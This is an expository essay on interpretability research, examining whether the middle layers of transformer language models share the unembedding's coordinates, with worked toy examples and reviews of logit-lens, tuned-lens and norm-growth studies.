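# Do the middle layers of language models share the output layer's geometry? Evidence from the logit lens and latent languages

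## What would it mean for a middle layer to share the output layer's geometry?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 32,000 entries in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The model computes its probabilities only after the last layer. Before that, it works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a given direction in the vector space may not represent the same thing in the middle layers as at the end.

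### From hidden state to probabilities

At each token position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. The value of this vector at one layer and one position is the hidden state, h_ℓ for layer ℓ. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

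h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where F_ℓ stands for everything the layer computes. (Because of attention, F_ℓ also depends on the states at earlier positions; the notation leaves that out.)

Three steps follow the last layer. The final normalization brings the state to a standard scale. In its RMSNorm form it divides each of the d coordinates by their root mean square r(h) and multiplies by a learned gain g:

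z_i = g_i · h_i / r(h), with r(h) = √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d)

In practice a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation, and usually adds a learned bias after the gain. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row u_v for every token v in the vocabulary. The dot product of that row with z is the token's score, or logit. Finally the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

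P(v) = exp(u_v · z) / Σ_w exp(u_w · z)

An unembedding can also add a separate bias for each token, but this bias is zero in widely used models (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026, *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*).

Now divide the probability of token a by that of token b. The sum in the denominator is the same for both and cancels, and the logarithm undoes the exponentials:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = u_a · z − u_b · z = (u_a − u_b) · z

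This quantity is the log-odds of a against b. It is linear in the normalized final state, with one fixed vector for each pair of tokens, but not quite linear in the raw state, because r(h) changes with h. Under RMSNorm, dividing by r(h) can shrink or stretch the margin between two tokens, but it cannot change which is more probable.

Suppose a model has three tokens and two dimensions, with rows king = (1, 2), queen = (1, −2) and table = (−1, 0). If the gains are 1 and the last hidden state is (7, −1), the root mean square is √(50/2) = 5, so z = (1.4, −0.2). The logits are 1.0 for "king", 1.8 for "queen" and −1.4 for "table", and the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.30, 0.67 and 0.03. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are (0, −4) · (1.4, −0.2) = 0.8, which matches the difference in their logits, 1.8 − 1.0. The first coordinate helps separate both words from "table" but doesn't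 affect this comparison, which depends only on the second.

### Concepts as directions

The second axis of the toy model is a direction that represents gender. The linear representation hypothesis holds that large models also represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature has such a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week, which are arranged on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because anyone can say that a feature without a direction is not one of the "some". Neither version explains why a network should arrange concepts this way, but two accounts trace the arrangement to next-token training.

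Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept through pairs of words that differ in nothing else: king and queen, man and woman. The concept has a direction in the unembedding if the row differences of all such pairs are parallel to a single vector γ. Put that into the log-odds formula and the result is

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = α γ · z

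with a positive factor α that may vary from pair to pair while γ stays the same. So the same vector that relates the words to one another also works as a linear measurement of the concept in the final state.

What training does not settle is the angle between two such directions. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every row u by Au and every final state z by A^(−T) z (the inverse transpose of A applied to z), and all the dot products stay as they were. So do the probabilities and the loss. The angles between rows, though, can come out quite different, and a statement such as "gender is orthogonal to language" has no content until someone chooses an inner product. Park and colleagues choose one in which concepts that can vary freely of each other are orthogonal. They assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept gives no information about the other,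 and they arrive at

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ y

where Cov(u) is the covariance of the unembedding rows. (The derivation leaves d scale factors free; they set them all to 1 and admit to having no principle for doing so.) In the toy vocabulary the covariance is diagonal with entries 8/9 and 8/3, so this inner product gives the first axis three times the weight of the second. It also converts a direction that measures a concept into one that changes it: the vector to add to the state is Cov(u)⁻¹γ.

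They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 27 concepts, ranging from verb endings to translation. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the row differences lined up with the concept's average direction much better than the differences between random word pairs did. When they added the male-to-female vector to the final state after "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen". The weakest part of the evidence is their finding that most pairs of concepts are nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. Golechha and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The log-odds formula does not depend on this orthogonality.

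The discussion so far assumes that row differences are parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for why they would be. Its model of text has a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some of them (royalty) and leaves others open (gender), and each complete setting of the concepts corresponds to one token. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the trained network gives the same log-odds of male against female, whatever the other concepts are. Jiang and colleagues call this log-odds matching, and it holds, for instance, if the concepts are independent. Then (u_king − u_queen) · z and (u_man − u_woman) · z equal the same constant for every such context. Since two vectors that have the same dot product with every z in a set can differ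 only in directions orthogonal to all of them, the two row differences coincide once those directions are projected out.

Real concepts are seldom independent, so the paper has a second argument for contexts that determine the gender. In those contexts the wrong word should get a probability of zero, which finite logits cannot produce, so gradient descent keeps pushing the vectors apart. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this problem, this drives all the row differences for one concept toward a common direction. If the context vectors are trained at the same time from a suitable initialization, their differences also move toward that direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were about 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, the match between sentence pairs and word pairs for the same translation concept was visible but much weaker.

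### Why the loss fixes coordinates only at the last layer

Neither account models the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues treat the map from context to vector as a lookup table, with a free vector for each context. Park and colleagues state that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues make the more general point that these proofs concern the vector that the unembedding acts on, so they cannot by themselves justify a claim about an earlier layer, such as layer 15.

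The training loss alone does not require a middle layer to use the output layer's coordinates, because the loss depends on a middle state only through what the later layers compute from it. Suppose a network holds the state h at layer ℓ, and call the rest of the computation R. A different network could hold Bh at that layer, for some invertible matrix B, then undo B and apply R. Both networks would give the same probabilities for every text, and so have the same loss. The last layer lacks this freedom. Once the unembedding's values are fixed, the final states must be in coordinates that fit it, because no later layer can convert them.

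In the toy model, let the state one layer before the end be h = (−1, 7), with the two axes swapped. The last layer computes F(h) = (h_2 − h_1, h_1 − h_2) = (8, −8). Adding this to h gives (7, −1), as before, so the output still favours "queen". A technique known as the logit lens skips the last layer and applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to h. This gives z = (−0.2, 1.4) and a probability of 91 per cent for "king". The logit lens is confidently wrong here even though h contains everything the network needs to answer "queen".

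Would a trained network do anything so awkward? The residual stream gives some reason to expect not. With the updates written out, the final logits in the formula of Belrose and colleagues are the unembedding of

Norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … )

so the middle state enters the last sum as it is, with weight one. What one layer writes stays in place until another removes it, and the swap above cost a whole layer's work. A network that writes "queen" early in the coordinates of the unembedding can leave it alone. This is an argument about convenience, however, and there is competition for the space. The state at one position also supplies attention at later positions, and each layer leaves material there for the next. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream the token embeddings (the vectors that enter at the bottom) and the unembedding rows occupy a relatively small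 fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of them free for other uses. They also saw hints of layers that delete what earlier ones wrote. The middle layers could thus agree with the output layer along some directions and have little to do with it along the rest.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream at every layer, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. This rotation also preserves the relation between the middle states and the unembedding rows, because it moves both in the same way. Only a change of coordinates between layers matters here. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) objects that analyses commonly carry a direction from one layer to another unaltered simply because both states have d entries. Having the same number of entries does not make two vectors comparable.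 Comparing them requires a map between the layers, even if that map turns out to be the identity. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) states its assumption explicitly. It first takes the basis to be the same at every layer, then repeats the analysis with a trained correction for each one.

The question is more pressing because the linear features that interest people are mostly not at the end of the network. Lee and colleagues collect studies in which linear measurement and steering work best around the middle. In one 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer was best for truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and several other traits. The clearest non-linear arrangements came most often from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem that the theory covers the end of the network while the best examples of linear features come from the middle. If middle states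 already lie in the output layer's coordinates, the softmax might explain those features after all.

### Four claims about a feature in a middle layer

"The model represents X linearly at layer 15" can mean that the state contains information about X, that a fitted linear map recovers it, that the unembedding recovers it directly from that layer, or that the model uses it. All of these except the third are true of the toy network with the swapped axes.

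X is present in a state if some function of the state, however complicated, returns X. Anything that affects the output meets this condition almost automatically, because the final state is a function of the layer's states at the current and earlier positions. Presence implies nothing about geometry, so it doesn't support the softmax explanation.

Most studies test recovery by a fitted map. Lee and colleagues define this by fixing a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution of texts, then asking whether there is a matrix W and a bias b for which Wh + b predicts the feature within a set error. A linear classifier trained for this purpose is called a probe. Because a probe is fitted to the layer's own coordinates, even a perfect one is compatible with any arrangement of the axes. As Yao and colleagues point out, if h is replaced by Ah and the probe w by A^(−T) w, the probe's output is identical.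 A probe can also find features for which the unembedding has no row. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished the player's own pieces from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers, although the network's vocabulary consists of moves.

The softmax explanation can still get something out of a fitted map, if the map carries the middle state all the way to the final one. Suppose z ≈ A h_ℓ + c on ordinary text. Then

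(u_a − u_b) · z ≈ Aᵀ(u_a − u_b) · h_ℓ + constant

and the middle layer has a linear feature that corresponds to the one at the output, in coordinates of its own. But this needs the layers in between to act almost linearly, which the softmax does not explain. There is the further worry that the map does work of its own: *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a map trained to match the output is better at showing what the model will predict than what it is computing at that layer.

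Native alignment is the stricter case, in which (u_a − u_b) · Norm(h_ℓ) gives the correct log-odds with nothing fitted. The log-odds are correct if they match what the state holds at that layer, which may be an intermediate step rather than the final answer, so a reading that disagrees with the output does not by itself show that alignment has failed. Alignment can also hold for some directions and not for others. Where it does hold, the accounts of Park and Jiang come closest to applying. The row difference that measures a concept at the output also measures it in the middle layers, and the residual stream can carry the concept to the output unchanged.

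Reading a feature from a state does not show whether the model uses it. Testing that requires altering the state and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) does for grammatical agreement. The toy network depends on a state that its unembedding decodes incorrectly, so a model can use a feature without native alignment. A natively aligned feature may also go unused, because a later layer can cancel it before it reaches the output.

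The model's use of a feature would support the softmax explanation only if the feature affects the output directly, through the sum in the residual stream. If it acts through the computations of later layers, its linear form could have another explanation. As Elhage and colleagues describe, every layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection, so any later layer can easily pick up a feature that lies along a direction, regardless of where the unembedding rows point.

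## What does the logit lens find at each layer?

The simplest test of native alignment is to decode a middle state with the unembedding and see whether the words make sense. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and named the method the logit lens. The lens treats the outputs of layer ℓ and all later layers as zero and decodes h_ℓ as if it were the final state. After the last layer, the reading is the model's own prediction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that any earlier reading presupposes native alignment. The method has no trained parts, so a sensible reading cannot come from a fitted map. A senseless reading is harder to interpret, because the state may hold no answer yet or may hold one in other coordinates.

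### First readings in GPT-2

nostalgebraist used a GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, and fed it part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Better guesses followed, and in most cases the field had narrowed a great deal by the middle layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens read "oreceptor" for a while before it settled on "oregressive". After "175" it read "million" and then moved to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The readings thus converge on what the model will predict, whether or not that is right. Belrose and colleagues describe the convergence as roughly monotone.

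Even this first set of examples had exceptions. Given a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word low until the last few layers.

What surprised nostalgebraist most was how fast the input token disappeared. To compare the readings at different layers, the post uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p:

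D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under p. By this measure, the reading after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. An addendum to the post weakens this point, because KL divergence is not a distance and the jump was far smaller with the input as the reference. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands in a vocabulary of 50,257, and the rank of the first "plasma" in the passage stayed especially high. So the input stops being the top reading almost immediately, but GPT-2 doesn't erase it.

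All of this comes from plots of a few passages. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) objects that the post offers no quantitative evidence for gradual refinement, and the post indeed has no averages over a large body of text.

In 2021 nostalgebraist extended the experiment to other models, among them GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The plain lens found little there. A variant of the method keeps the last layer, L:

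Norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ))

The extended lens feeds the middle state directly into layer L, the last layer, and decodes the result. nostalgebraist reported that a modified decoder helped dramatically with some models, while Belrose and colleagues call this extension only partly successful. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Better results would not have been evidence for native alignment, because the last layer may convert the state into the output's coordinates. In the toy network with the swapped axes, the extended lens would always be right because the last layer does this conversion.

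### Why would a network refine its answer in place?

Nostalgebraist had a second reason for expecting the coordinates to stay the same, besides the ease of leaving a residual stream unchanged. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights and so favours many small changes over one big one. (Ten weights of 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of a single weight of 1.) But this predicts a gradual departure from the input as well as a gradual approach to the output, and GPT-2 showed only the gradual approach to the output.

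Belrose and colleagues take a more formal argument from earlier work on image classifiers. Write 𝓛(h) for the loss that results from applying the readout directly to a state h. If a layer's update F is small, then

𝓛(h + F) ≈ 𝓛(h) + F · ∇𝓛(h)

and, adding up the layers from ℓ to the end,

𝓛(final state) ≈ 𝓛(h_ℓ) + Σ_j F_j · ∇𝓛(h_j)

Training lowers the left-hand side. To first order, it can do so by making the products on the right negative, so that each layer moves the state against the gradient. Iterative inference is the idea that layers work this way, improving one running guess instead of building an answer from parts.

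The connection with the unembedding shows up in the gradient. With respect to the normalized state z it is

Σ_v P(v) u_v − u_y

where y is the token that actually comes next. An update of z that opposes this gradient raises the logit of y above the probability-weighted average of all the logits. Such an update therefore writes, at least partly, in the coordinates of the output layer.

The argument assumes that each layer's update is small, which isn't always true. In the toy network, the last layer's update is (8, −8), longer than the state it modifies. If the correct answer is "queen", the product of that update with the gradient is about +0.5, so the approximation predicts a slightly higher loss, but the full step cuts the loss from 5.7 to 0.4. Training also doesn't require every term to be negative, since only the total matters. We therefore need measurements to tell whether real layers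 behave as the argument suggests.

Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's update and the gradient in Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer EleutherAI model, on about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

That cosine is small, but it has to be compared with chance. Each vector in the test covers 2,048 token positions of 4,096 dimensions, or 8,388,608 numbers in all. Random vectors of that length have cosines of around 0.0003 in magnitude, and only one random pair in twenty fell below −0.0006. Virtually all the observed cosines fell below that value, so the tendency to oppose the gradient is real.

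It is much less clear that opposing the gradient is most of what a layer does. At a cosine of −0.05, only 0.25 per cent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest is at right angles to it. That part could include information for later positions, intermediate steps, or a slow change of coordinates. But a small cosine doesn't show that the layers do little to improve the prediction. The gradient depends on the word that came next, which isn't part of the model's input, so even an ideal update to the prediction would align with it imperfectly. A small component can also change the loss considerably if the vectors are long.

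The result is also relevant to geometry only if the gradient comes from applying the readout directly to the middle state, as in the derivation. A gradient passed back through the later layers, as in ordinary training, would give the same products in any coordinates, just as a fitted probe would give the same output.

### Removing one layer and removing all the rest

Belrose and colleagues replaced each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn with a step that leaves its input unchanged. Removing the first layer seriously harmed the model, but removing any other layer caused a barely visible increase in loss. If neighbouring layers used very different coordinates, removing one should ruin the model. Belrose and colleagues cite the same pattern in residual image classifiers, where earlier researchers had taken it as a sign that adjacent layers hold similar representations.

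This is evidence against a sudden change of axes at a single layer, but weaker evidence against a gradual one. If a network rotated its coordinates by 90 degrees in total, spread evenly over 31 layers, each layer would contribute about 3 degrees, and removing one would have little effect. Applying the logit lens at an early layer skips nearly all of these rotations, so it would read along directions almost perpendicular to the correct ones.

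Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with less reassuring results. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on predictions at later positions, but for the current token the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Belrose and colleagues averaged the loss over a large corpus, while Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change in the output probabilities across ten mathematics problems, so a layer that is occasionally vital would stand out only in the second test. Still, the later study shows that the late layers of a newer model do more than make minor refinements to an answer that is already there.

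### Where the lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues report poor results for GPT-Neo, BLOOM (a large multilingual model) and OPT-125M (a small model from Meta). In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2.

One possible explanation is that many models have "tied" embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix for the input embedding and the unembedding. The state for the token "king" then starts as the unembedding row for "king". In the toy vocabulary that row is (1, 2), and decoding it before the first layer gives "king" a probability of 97 per cent. The lens will keep returning the input token until some layer removes or outweighs this vector.

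Tying cannot fully explain the echo, though, because GPT-2 also has tied embeddings, and its first layer pushes the input token well down the ranking. BLOOM, OPT-125M and GPT-Neo also tie their embeddings by default in their public code, while Pythia has two separate matrices. Tying puts the input token in a form that the lens can read, but whether the echo persists depends on what the early layers do with it. To measure how much of BLOOM's echo comes from the leftover input embedding, one could subtract that embedding from the middle state and decode again, or train the same network with and without tying.

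If leftover input causes the echo, the echo is a failure to predict the next token but arguably not a failure of alignment. The state contains the input token along that token's unembedding row, and the lens reads it correctly. But one strong component like this can hide everything else in the state.

Bias is a more general problem. Belrose and colleagues average the lens's probability for each token over a whole corpus, do the same for the model's final output, and take the KL divergence between the two averages. This measures only systematic error, since errors that vary from text to text can cancel out. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens the model favours, on average, about a sixteenth of the probability that the final output gives them. For comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between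 the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size.

Belrose and colleagues argue that the readings shouldn't be treated as a rational observer's changing beliefs, because anyone who knew the bias could predict which way they will move. The size of the bias alone does not show whether the middle layers share the output layer's axes, because the bias can have several causes. The later layers may add roughly the same vector c to every state. Leaving it out would shift the log-odds of a against b by about (u_a − u_b) · c on every text, so the lens would be badly biased even if all of its axes were correct. A rotation of the axes or a few outlier dimensions with very large values can also produce bias.

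### How deep are the first sensible readings in newer models?

GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT date from 2019 to 2022. Studies from 2025 and 2026 applied the lens to more recent open models and measured the results more systematically. They use different criteria for a good reading, and the depth at which they first find one ranges from halfway through the network to nearly the end.

Csordás and colleagues report the early end of that range. In Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence between the lens and the final output starts to fall around the middle of the network, and the lens's five most likely tokens begin to overlap with the model's own, though agreement is not yet good. At about the same depth, the layers' updates switch from mostly opposing the existing state to reinforcing it.

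In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) set explicit thresholds for twelve models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family or derived from it. The average overlap between the two top-five lists first passes 30 per cent (1.5 tokens out of five) only at 86 to 97 per cent of the depth, which is layer 58 at the earliest in the 64-layer models. The KL divergence drops below half of its maximum somewhat sooner, at 75 to 95 per cent, with one exception at 7 per cent. A threshold set at half the maximum depends heavily on the one layer where the maximum occurs, and Hu and colleagues say their lens measures are somewhat unstable. In the same models, the switch from opposing the state to reinforcing it comes at 43 to 75 per cent, always before the top-five overlap passes 30 per cent.

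Readings become sensible about two thirds of the way up the model under an easier criterion, which is that the lens favors the right kind of word, even if it isn't the correct one. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories about families that end in an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The answer is one of fourteen words, from "mother" to "niece". They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi models, up to 14 billion parameters, and in all of them the lens put a very high probability on those fourteen words from about two thirds of the way up. Phi-4 reached that point earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest, while in the Pythia models the probability rose and fell across layers. Many of the models failed to identify the correct relation even at the output.

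The gap between two thirds and nine tenths therefore depends partly on what counts as success. A state can put nearly all its probability on family relations while its top five tokens are in the wrong order or include the wrong relatives. The model family also matters, because Qwen2.5, the only one in the study by Hu and colleagues, is the late one in the comparison by Curth and colleagues.

Results are just as uneven for models that take in sound or images. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) counts a reading as correct if the model's final choice is among the lens's top three. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-Omni reaches 40 per cent in the middle layers and climbs further from layer 21, whereas accuracy for Kimi-Audio stays at zero until layer 19 and then rises steeply. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) attaches an image encoder to a large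 language model and checks whether the lens ranks "dog" above "cat" on the parts of a photograph that show a dog. The effect was weak and erratic before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 "dog" also tended to rank higher on pictures of cats, which looks like the bias towards certain words again. The test used only six photographs of each animal. The image states also start from an adapter's output rather than from token embeddings, so there is less reason to expect them to begin near the unembedding rows.

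The lens's predictions also do not always move steadily towards the final output. Curth and colleagues found that in almost all their models the probability of the fourteen family words dips again in the last layers, as the model spreads probability over more words. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning on the longest stories. The lens was right up to half the time at intermediate layers, but the model's final answer was right only 10 per cent of the time and was often a blank line. The prompts did not follow the chat format that this model expects, which may be part of the reason. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than guessing, yet trained probes recovered the letter counts from early and middle layers, and some components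 of the last two layers suppressed the correct answer. In such cases the lens may be correctly reading an answer that later layers discard.

A late match can also reflect either a longer computation or a change of axes. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025), GPT-2 answered questions using several documents, and the correct token typically first ranked at the top in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, the model took more layers to settle on the answer. This fits a longer computation, since a document's position gives no obvious reason for the axes to change.

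Csordás and colleagues interpret the second half of Llama 3.1 70B as refining a prediction that is largely in place. Their skipping experiment is equally consistent with late layers converting a finished answer into the unembedding's coordinates, since such layers would also matter for the current token but hardly at all for later ones. Under either interpretation, the logit lens should improve from the middle onward.

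## Do growing norms and the final normalization distort what is read from early layers?

Some poor readings from early layers may come from the final normalization rather than from a change of axes. Hidden states get longer as they pass through the network, and training fits this normalization only to the states that leave the last layer. The logit lens also applies it to early states, which differ in size and composition. The difference in composition can ruin the reading, though the difference in size is harmless.

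### How fast the states grow

The norm of a state is its length, √(h_1² + … + h_d²), which equals √d times the root mean square r(h). In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured the norm at every layer of GPT2-XL, the 48-layer model on which nostalgebraist first tried the lens. It grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly 4.9-fold in total. Most of the other models they looked at also had long phases of exponential growth. The norm grew faster in the smallest GPT-2 models than in GPT2-XL, and it fell in some EleutherAI models, which surprised them.

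Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that a layer can more easily outweigh old material, by writing slightly longer vectors than the layer before, than erase it. To erase an old vector v, a layer would have to write −v at exactly the right length, but it receives only a normalized copy of the residual stream, which does not contain that length. Some of the growth seems to come from the weights, since the attention matrices of GPT2-XL grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. They say they can only guess why the growth would be useful to the model.

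*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a similar argument with numbers. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about √L, so the next layer's output must be about that long to overwrite it. The layers of GPT2-XL fall well short of overwriting the state this way. An update as long as the state and at right angles to it would lengthen the state by 41 per cent, whereas each layer of GPT2-XL lengthens it by 4.5 per cent.

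*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked the growth during training. In the usual design, pre-LN, the model normalizes the input of each attention and feed-forward part but not the output. In a 1.5-billion-parameter pre-LN model, the variance of the hidden states grew linearly with depth before training and roughly exponentially after it. If the model also normalizes each output, as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do, every part adds about the same variance and the growth stays close to linear. With variance proportional to depth, the norm would rise less than threefold between layers 5 and 41. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that among pre-LN models of the same width, deeper ones have a higher variance at the last layer.

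The "curse of depth" is the idea that this growth leaves the late layers with little to contribute. One proposed remedy divides the normalized input of layer ℓ by √ℓ. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested it and found that the models made no better use of their late layers, so growth may not be the main cause of the problem, at least in that setting.

### The final normalization cancels the length

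Multiply a state by any positive number c. Its root mean square is multiplied by c too, and the two factors cancel:

Norm(c·h) = Norm(h)

In the toy model, the states (−1, 7) and (−10, 70) both give "king" a probability of 91 per cent. Multiplying the state by c doesn't change LayerNorm's output either, because the mean and standard deviation also scale with c. The tiny constant under the root makes the equality slightly inexact, but this matters only for states close to zero. The proof in *Centered Ablation* (2026), which studies the effect of removing a direction from the last state, relies on the fact that RMSNorm "forgets the length" of the state.

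Norm growth alone therefore cannot distort a logit-lens reading. If the states at layers 5 and 41 differed only in length, their readings would be identical.

What growth does change is the weight of early material in later states. Let w be a vector that some layer writes and that no later layer alters. Its contribution to the log-odds of a against b, as measured at layer ℓ under RMSNorm, is

(u_a − u_b) · (g ∘ w) / r(h_ℓ)

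where g ∘ w is w with each coordinate multiplied by its gain. The numerator stays fixed and the denominator grows. Suppose w contributes log-odds of 3 at layer 5 of GPT2-XL, enough on its own to favour a by 95 to 5. At layer 41 the same vector contributes about 0.6, or 65 to 35. A component can thus be in the coordinates of the unembedding from the start, survive to the end, and still count for little in the answer, unless some later layer amplifies it.

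Growing norms also affect direct logit attribution, which splits the final logits into one part for each component that wrote to the residual stream and divides every part by the scale factor of the last state. An early component looks small compared with its reading at the layer where it arose, because the last state's scale factor is larger. The parts add up to the final logits, apart from any constant term, but they don't give the effect of removing a component, because removing it also changes the scale factor.

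Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final state, normalized again, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the part attributed to that head. The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average true effect. They then fine-tuned the GPT-2 models until every normalization could divide by a fixed number instead of the state's own standard deviation. The loss rose by only about 0.03 in GPT-2 XL, and in GPT-2 Small the discrepancy fell to zero. Such models would also be useful for testing the logit lens, because its readings would depend on the state's length. The lens would divide a short early state by a constant suited to long final states, which would make the distribution over tokens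 flatter.

### Gains and missing averages

The division is the only non-linear part of the normalization. Baroni and colleagues note that the gain, the bias and the subtraction of the mean can all be folded into the neighbouring weights. The gain is therefore really part of the unembedding. For example, if last-layer states are always large in the first coordinate, training might give that coordinate a gain of 0.1 to compensate. If an early layer keeps something important there at ordinary size, the lens reduces it to a tenth. This is a true but mild failure of native alignment, because the axes match and only the scale is wrong. Subtracting the mean does less damage because it removes only one direction out of hundreds or thousands.

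The average contribution of the later layers is a more serious omission, since leaving it out biases the lens even when every axis is right. Belrose and colleagues first correct for it with a trained vector b_ℓ for each layer:

Norm(h_ℓ + b_ℓ), followed by the unembedding

The vector shifts every state at layer ℓ by the same amount, but it cannot rotate or stretch them. If this correction alone made the early readings sensible, that would be good evidence that the early layers already used the same axes as the output layer.

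Norm growth makes this test harder to interpret. Later layers write longer vectors, so their average may be much longer than an early state. If b_ℓ is four times as long as h_ℓ, their sum points mostly along b_ℓ, and the reading is nearly the same for every text. Training would still favour such a b_ℓ at a layer that holds little information about the next token, because the best constant guess is the average distribution of next tokens. The reading would then consist of common words that came from the correction.

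*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that bias terms in a chess-playing network may correct for differences in coordinates between layers, or may encode learned expectations about the task. Its lens therefore has no trained parts and leaves out the biases of the later layers.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* raises the same problem. With the tuned lens, which includes a trained bias, the top token read after the first layer of Pythia 6.9B was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the final predictions. The paper concludes that the model begins with statistical guesses and reports ablations of the lens as support. But a trained bias would produce much the same pattern even if the state contained no guess.

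### One coordinate a thousand times larger than the rest

Take a state with 4,096 coordinates, of which one is 1,000 and all the others have a magnitude of 1. Without the large coordinate the root mean square would be 1. With it,

r(h) = √((1,000² + 4,095) / 4,096) ≈ 15.7

Before the gains, the normalization divides every ordinary coordinate by 15.7 and reduces the large one to about 64. Any log-odds that depend on the ordinary coordinates shrink almost 16-fold.

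The shrinking changes the probabilities drastically. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the ordinary coordinates would put one token 10 logits above all the others, which are tied. The softmax would give that token 41 per cent. After the shrinking, its lead is 0.64 logits. It still ranks first, but its probability drops to 0.006 per cent, about twice what it would get if all tokens were equally likely.

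It ranks first only if the large coordinate doesn't favour some tokens over others. If the unembedding rows of two tokens, with the gain included, differ by just 0.05 in that coordinate, this adds 64 × 0.05 = 3.2 to their log-odds, five times the lead left from the ordinary coordinates. The lens would then return the same few tokens regardless of the text.

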